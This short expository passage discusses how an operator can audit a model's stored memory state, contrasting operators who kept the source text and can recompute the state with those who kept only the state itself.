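How hard a state file is to audit depends partly on whether the operator kept the text that produced it. An operator with the full text, the weights and the starting state can replace any user's state with one recomputed from these records, which removes anything that came from elsewhere. The auditor still can't see which parts of the text the model will act on, but the same is true of a transformer reading a long transcript. An operator that kept only the state can test the model's current behaviour or erase the whole memory, but can't recompute the state or trace a change in behaviour to the conversation that caused it.
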